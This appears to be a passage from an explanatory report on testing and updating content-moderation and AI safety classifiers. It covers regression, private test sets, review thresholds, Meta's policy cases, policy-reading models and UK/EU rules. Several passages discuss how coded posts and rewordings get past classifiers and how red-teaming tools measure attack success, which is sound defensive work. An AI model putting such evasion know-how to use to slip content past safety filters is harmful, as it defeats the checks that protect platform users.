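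Newer models can also lose correct answers when they are updated. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to open language models. On one set of programming problems, each update they compared broke between 17 and 40 of the 121 to 296 solutions that the old version had got right. They tested whether signals such as the model's confidence could predict which answers would break, but no signal worked best across all tasks and updates. Rerunning the full test suite is therefore safer than guessing which cases need it.

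A practical release rule allows no failures in a short list of severe cases, such as explicit threats, and a small number elsewhere. Requiring every old case to keep passing would block nearly every release, because changing only the random seed could cause 20 to 40 new failures in a suite of 1,000 cases. Engineers can also reduce these negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Xie and colleagues trained new models to stay close to the old model's outputs, which cut negative flips by about a third. Taking a majority vote of five models cut them by 56% when the new version used the same base model, but by only 21% when it used a larger one.

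Developers can see a regression suite and may tune the classifier to it, so the team also needs a test set that developers cannot see. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared safety classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new private ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the private ones. Its developers may have trained it on the public prompts, but the private ones were also less openly harmful, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored only 6.5 points lower on the private prompts.

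Even a private set becomes less reliable with use. Suppose engineers test 20 versions on 400 private cases, and every version's true accuracy is 80%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 84% by luck. The team should use the private set only for final candidates and replace its cases regularly.

When the test cases change, the old version of a classifier must be scored on the new cases too. Roblox reported an F1 of 94% for the first version of its classifier in 2025. According to Roblox's model card for the second version, the new classifier scores 90.5% on an updated test set. The first version scores only 63.4% on that set, so comparing the 94% with the 90.5% would wrongly suggest that the classifier had got worse. The new version can also read the surrounding conversation, which probably accounts for part of its lead. When two versions score near the top of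 a test, Roblox runs the same red-teaming tool against both and compares how often attacks succeed.

### Release checks, trial runs and rollback

A new version should meet limits on both its false positive rate and its false negative rate, overall and for each group and language. Retraining can shift all the scores, so a threshold chosen for the old model may produce very different error rates with the new one. Small changes in these rates also matter at scale. Roblox users send about 6.1 billion chat messages a day, so a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the false positive rate would block roughly 600,000 more harmless messages daily.

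Before release, engineers can run the new version in shadow mode, where it scores live posts while the old version still makes the decisions. Pinterest did this for three weeks before releasing its classifier. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a robotics study, reports that shadow runs exposed an average of 17 policy-related changes in behaviour per run that isolated testing had missed.

Reviewers can compare two versions by labelling only the posts on which they disagree, since each version makes the same number of mistakes on the rest. Suppose the versions disagree on 2,000 of a million posts:

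| Decision | Posts | Violating | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new version flags | 1,200 | 300 | 900 |
| Only the old version flags | 800 | 100 | 700 |

The new version catches 300 violations that the old one missed but misses 100 that the old one caught, a net gain of 200. It also wrongly flags 200 more permitted posts (900 − 700). Reviewers needed only 2,000 labels to get these counts. Whether the change is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

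Both versions may miss the same posts, so this comparison doesn't give either one's overall miss rate. Reviewers can estimate that rate by checking a random sample of the posts that the classifier passes and weighting the results. If they check one in 50 and find ten violations, those ten represent about 500. If they also find 3,500 violations among the posts it flagged, the estimated miss rate is 500 / 4,000, or 12.5%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 10 / 3,510, or about 0.3%. Gao and colleagues use the same method to correct for uneven auditing at Pinterest.

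Shadow mode can't show how users will respond, because the new version doesn't yet remove anything. After release, the team still has to watch appeals, user reports and fresh random samples. It should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, such as a sharp rise in successful appeals, and keep the old model along with its threshold and policy text so that engineers can restore all three at once. *Pioneer Agent* automates rollback by reverting to an earlier version if a new one performs worse. Rolling back also brings back the failures that the update fixed, so the team may need people to review the most harmful of them until the next version is ready.

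## Changing the policy, the threshold and the review process

Before deciding whether to retrain the classifier, move its threshold or rewrite the rule, a team has to find out whether the model misapplied a clear rule or the rule was unclear on that case.

### Model error or policy gap

The team gives the misclassified posts to trained reviewers, who apply the written rule without seeing the classifier's decision.

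| Result | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree with one another but not with the classifier | Model error | Training data or threshold |
| Reviewers disagree, even after rereading the rule | Policy gap | The rule |
| Reviewers and classifier agree, but the outcome seems wrong | A clear rule with a bad effect | The rule |
| Policy experts agree, but everyday reviewers decide differently | Review error | Guidance, training or the way posts reach reviewers |

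*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gives examples of the first two problems, drawn from Bluesky posts that two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, labelled differently. Where Gemma 4 chose "sexual" and Qwen3.5 chose "porn", annotators preferred Gemma 4's label in 89% of cases, so Qwen3.5 was probably misapplying a workable distinction. Where Gemma 4 chose "rude" and Qwen3.5 chose "safe", annotators agreed on the better label only 40% of the time, which suggests a gap in the rule. The gap may exist only in the public wording, because Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules its moderators use.

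Some disagreement comes from inexperience. Alipour and colleagues examined 11,587 pairs of conflicting decisions by Reddit moderators and found that the moderator who decided later had, on average, 51 days more experience. Among disputed cases that began with a bot and ended with a person, 93% were removals that the person reversed. These cases include only conflicting decisions, so the figure doesn't show how often bots are wrong. It does suggest that the bot mistakes people notice are mostly over-moderation, which a team could reduce without rewriting any community's rules.

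### What a team can change

The speeds in this table are rough guides for a classifier trained on labelled examples.

| Change | When it helps | Main cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule text | Reviewers read the rule in different ways | Consultation, reviewer training and relabelling | Months |
| Named proxy term | A word sometimes stands in for a protected group | Wrongful removal of its other uses | Weeks to months |
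| Exception | The rule bans posts it should allow, such as counter-speech | Violators can imitate the permitted use | Weeks to months |
| Different threshold | The scores rank posts well, but the cut-off is in the wrong place | More errors of one kind | Hours, once reviewers have labelled a sample |
| Human review band | People can judge posts that the classifier can't | Reviewers' time, distress and delay | Days, if trained reviewers are available |

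A new rule, proxy term or exception can also change the correct labels in the test set. The team has to relabel the affected cases before comparing the classifier's old and new scores.

### A threshold and a review band

Take the earlier example of a million posts, 0.5% of them violating, and a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Suppose those rates come from a threshold of 0.90, and the scores are spread like this:

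| Score | Violating posts | Permitted posts | Share violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.98 | 3,000 | 300 | 91% |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 1,500 | 9,650 | 13% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 200 | 9,950 | 2% |
| Below 0.80 | 300 | 975,100 | 0.03% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would catch 200 more violations and flag 9,950 more permitted posts, or about 50 for each extra violation caught. Overall precision would fall from 31% to 19%, which understates the problem because only 2% of the extra flags would be correct. The change makes sense only if missing a violation does more harm than about 50 wrongful flags.

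A review band, a range of scores in which people decide whether to remove a post, can work better than a single threshold. Suppose the platform automatically removes posts scoring above 0.98 and sends those scoring from 0.90 to 0.98 to reviewers, who judge 95% of violating posts and 95% of permitted posts correctly. It would then remove 4,425 violating posts and about 780 permitted ones. Automatically removing everything above 0.90 would catch 75 more violating posts but raise the number of permitted posts removed to 9,950.

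At a minute per post, reviewing that band would take 186 hours, and reviewers would see one violating post every seven minutes on average. In the band from 0.80 to 0.90, they would see one every 51 minutes. If they were equally accurate there, extending review to that band would remove about 500 permitted posts and only 190 violating ones.

People also need to check some decisions outside the band, particularly on appeal. Quartz describes a case in which Meta's systems removed a post and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, with no human review. An appeal decided this way is unlikely to correct the classifier's mistakes. Automated appeals can also leave violations up. According to Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech*, users reported a Holocaust denial post on Instagram six times, and Meta automatically rejected an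 appeal against its decision to leave the post up.

### Naming "Zionist" as a proxy

Meta's 2024 rule on "Zionist" responded to a gap in its hate speech policy. The policy protected Jews and Israelis, but "Zionist" can also mean a supporter of a political movement. Arab News' *Meta expands hate speech policy to remove more posts targeting ‘Zionists’* reports that the earlier policy treated the word as a proxy for Jewish or Israeli people in only two narrow circumstances. Meta concluded that this guidance "does not sufficiently address" how people used the term, according to ABC 17 News' *Meta will now remove some posts attacking ‘Zionists’*.

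Meta took the question to its Policy Forum in March 2024, consulted 145 stakeholders from civil society and academia, and announced the new rule on 9 July. The rule covers posts that attack "Zionists" with antisemitic stereotypes or threats and are not explicitly about the political movement. *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024) lists dehumanising comparisons, calls for harm and denials of existence among the attacks Meta would now remove.

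7amleh (2024), a Palestinian digital rights group, objected with Jewish Voice for Peace and other partners that the update would further conflate a political ideology with Jewish or Israeli identity. A test set built like the one for "globalist", with criticism of Zionism as the permitted use, can show how far this happens in practice. It should also include posts that both discuss Zionism as a movement and use a stereotype, because the rule's wording doesn't make it obvious how to label them.

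Meta left one boundary undecided and asked the Oversight Board how to treat content that uses a proxy term for nationality to compare people to criminals, such as "Zionists are war criminals".

### Emoji and reclaimed terms

A clear rule can still fail in enforcement. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emoji to refer to Black people. One was a Brazilian video about football clubs competing for young players, and the other was a comment under an Irish video that condemned racism. Meta's rule, which the Board found clear enough, already banned comparing Black people to apes, and the company's internal guidance listed the monkey emoji as a possible way of doing so.

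Several parts of the moderation process failed. The classifier labeled the Brazilian video as permitted. It took no action on the Irish comment because it could not confidently identify the comment as English. A routing fault sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese, and human reviewers upheld both decisions on appeal. Meta removed the posts only after the Board selected the cases. Retraining the classifier on more emoji might have helped with the video, but not with the language check or the routing.

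Other choices by Meta make such misses more likely. The company told the Board that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations, to avoid wrongful removals. Since January 2025, it has generally removed hateful conduct only after user reports or escalations from trusted partners, although it can still act without them in crises and for high-risk trends. It has also added language models for a second check, mainly of posts already flagged for removal, which can prevent wrongful removals but does little to catch violations that the classifier missed.

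Banning the emoji would have been a poor remedy. The Board studied the 150 public posts containing it that had the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram, and found that people mostly used it with monkey videos, memes and pranks. In discussions about Black people, some posts used it as an insult, some commented on racism, and some apparently came from Black users joking about themselves, though the Board could not verify who they were. Reclaimed slurs, such as those in the Board's earlier case about LGBTQ+ Arabs, pose the same problem for a classifier.

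The Board recommended that Meta audit its training data for emoji in all languages and asked for detailed results of the first audit. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), updated in April 2026, says the company is implementing the recommendation in full. But Meta says its training data already includes hateful uses of emoji, and it promises only to consider how to share relevant findings with the Board confidentially. Meta accepted a recommendation to monitor emoji abuse around events such as the World Cup, and said it already coordinates its work against hateful campaigns, as the Board had asked. These responses don't give outsiders a way to check whether the classifier has improved.

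Meta also plans to expand the classifiers' training data with examples that its newer AI systems have acted on. Unless people check the labels on those examples, the classifiers could learn the newer systems' mistakes.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Like ShieldGemma, some newer classifiers take the policy as input with each request, so a company can change a rule without retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models of this kind. The user supplies a policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about them before giving a label.

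OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results on three tests:

| Model | Several policies at once, all correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
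| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |

The multi-policy scores look low partly because an answer counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. With ten policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each, independently, would score only 48%.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total compute to safety reasoning in some launches. To save time, it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal model examines.

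This arrangement limits what the policy-reading model can catch. If the fast classifier forwards 80% of violations and the policy-reading model recognises 90% of those, overall recall is 72%. A coded post that gets a low score from the fast classifier never reaches the policy-reading model, which might have recognised it. Testers therefore have to test the whole system as well as the policy-reading model.

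A more recent comparison, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models Bluesky's policy and 1,000 real posts chosen at random. Human annotators had judged 2.7% of the posts to be violations.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 41 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16% | 50% | 24 |
| Bluesky's live system | 100% | 12% | 22 |

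With only about 27 violations in the sample, each recall figure could be off by almost 20 points. Gemini 3.5 clearly found more violations than Bluesky's system, but nearly half of its flags were wrong, so it would suit a review queue better than automatic removal. Bluesky's results could reflect a deliberately high threshold, but the study could not test this.

Gemini 3.5 cost between $26 and $49 to label the study's 4,000 posts, depending on how much policy text the prompt included. At the higher rate, a million posts would cost about $12,000. When examples of past decisions replaced the detailed rules, Gemini 3.5 did about equally well, with an F1 of 59, but cost 2.7 times as much.

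### Testing the wording

When a classifier takes the policy text as input, that text is part of the system being tested. In the Bluesky study, adding detailed rules to short label definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Editing the policy text can therefore change error rates as much as changing the threshold.

A model may also fail to follow the policy text. Llama Guard 4, trained on a fixed list of harms, improved from an F1 of 14 to 24 when given Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 44. Shieldstral, trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of those flags were correct.

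*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this directly with images whose correct label depends on the policy in force. Existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow a changed rule. *LPG* (2026) suggests one reason: models that reason freely tend to skim the policy and rely on ideas about safety from their training. It therefore has the model work in a fixed order, analysing the writer's intent, picking out the relevant rules and then giving a verdict.

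Testers can check for such problems by keeping the posts the same and changing the policy:

| Change to the policy | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Reverse a rule, for example by allowing insults it had banned | Decisions on those insults change |
| Reword a rule without changing its meaning | No decision changes |
| Add an unrelated rule | No decision changes on posts it doesn't cover |
| Add an exception for counter-speech | Only decisions on counter-speech change |

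The last check would help explain results like ShieldGemma's, where an added line about reclaimed slurs also lowered scores for derogatory uses. Testers can also look for rules that a model seems not to apply. When asked to justify its decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma 4 never cited half of the policy's 177 rules. Many of those rules may not have been relevant to the posts, so to test an uncited rule, the tester would need to write a post that only that rule covers.

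The amount of reasoning a model does can also affect its results. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model with a fast mode that gives a label immediately, a slow mode that considers the rules one by one, and a hybrid mode that stops early if it is confident. A platform that uses the fast mode for most posts can't rely on test results from the slow one. It should also rerun its regression suite after every policy edit, as it would after retraining.

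### What regulators require

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice with measures that services can take to comply. Ofcom's *Draft Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, which it issued in final form in February 2025, recommends that large services and those with several serious risks:

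- write internal content policies, which they need not publish
- set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation decisions, and measure their performance
- track new kinds of illegal content and update their policies in response.

The services choose their own accuracy targets. The code is more specific about hash matching, which compares images with a database of known child sexual abuse material. It recommends that services balance precision against recall, record how they did so, review the balance at least every six months and have people check an appropriate share of the matches. The recommendation doesn't cover text classifiers, though these steps would suit them equally well.

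Ofcom has since gone further on images. Its *Online Safety* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends technology that can detect previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse, and hash matching for terrorism content. *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the minister's statement to Parliament that day, presented amendments to four codes and a new code on proactive technologies. The measures still have to complete the parliamentary process. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using such technology for a broader range of harms.

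Separately, Ofcom has advised the government on minimum accuracy standards for tools Ofcom could require platforms to use against terrorism and child abuse content. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom favoured audit-based accreditation and rejected mandatory independent testing. Ofcom also monitors some platforms' results. In October 2026, X submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

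The European Union relies more on publication. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must report twice a year, and other services once a year, using templates that took effect in July 2025. Very large platforms have to give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, broken down by official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues compiled the overall figures for the second half of 2025, including these:

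| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| YouTube, user content | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported near-perfect accuracy while missing almost half of violations, which is possible because violations are rare. YouTube's recall would mean it missed more than 99% of violations, a figure so extreme that it may reflect an unusual way of counting. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, which can hide poor performance in a minority language.

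The act also requires very large platforms to assess their systemic risks and pay for independent audits every year. Drawing on these assessments and audits, an EU report lists automated detection of emoji codes for drug sales among notable safety measures, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. Future editions will cover best practice in more detail as data on how well such measures work becomes available. Neither Ofcom's code nor the EU templates set a maximum error rate for a hate speech classifier.

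### What to publish

Publishing a detailed list of failures lets outsiders check whether a company has fixed them, but it also shows people how to get violations past the classifier. The risk depends on the kind of failure. A list of counter-speech posts that a classifier wrongly removes gives evaders little help, so testers can usually publish false positives in full. They should be more careful with misses, especially new codes and rewordings that work on many different messages, because publishing these does more additional harm than repeating a well-known code.

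For sensitive misses, testers can publish the failure type, the error rates and the test method while withholding the exact wording. They can give the full list to the company first, and to vetted researchers under an agreement. A confidential report to an oversight body, like the one Meta is considering, protects the details, but the public must rely on that body's judgement. An independent group could provide a stronger check by keeping some unpublished cases of each failure type, running them before and after the fix, and publishing both scores.

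The number of failures alone is a poor measure of progress. If testers find 200 failures in 1,000 attempts on an old classifier and 400 in 5,000 on its replacement, the count has doubled but the failure rate has fallen from 20% to 8%. Comparing the rates is fair only if equally skilled testers worked in the same way both times.

A count also gives equal weight to very different problems. If 380 of the 400 failures repeat one trick, a single fix might remove all 380, while the other 20 could each have a different cause. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and confirmed failures for each type, the classifier version and test date, and how the testers chose their examples. The company can add an estimate of how often each type occurs in live traffic, which outsiders usually can't measure.
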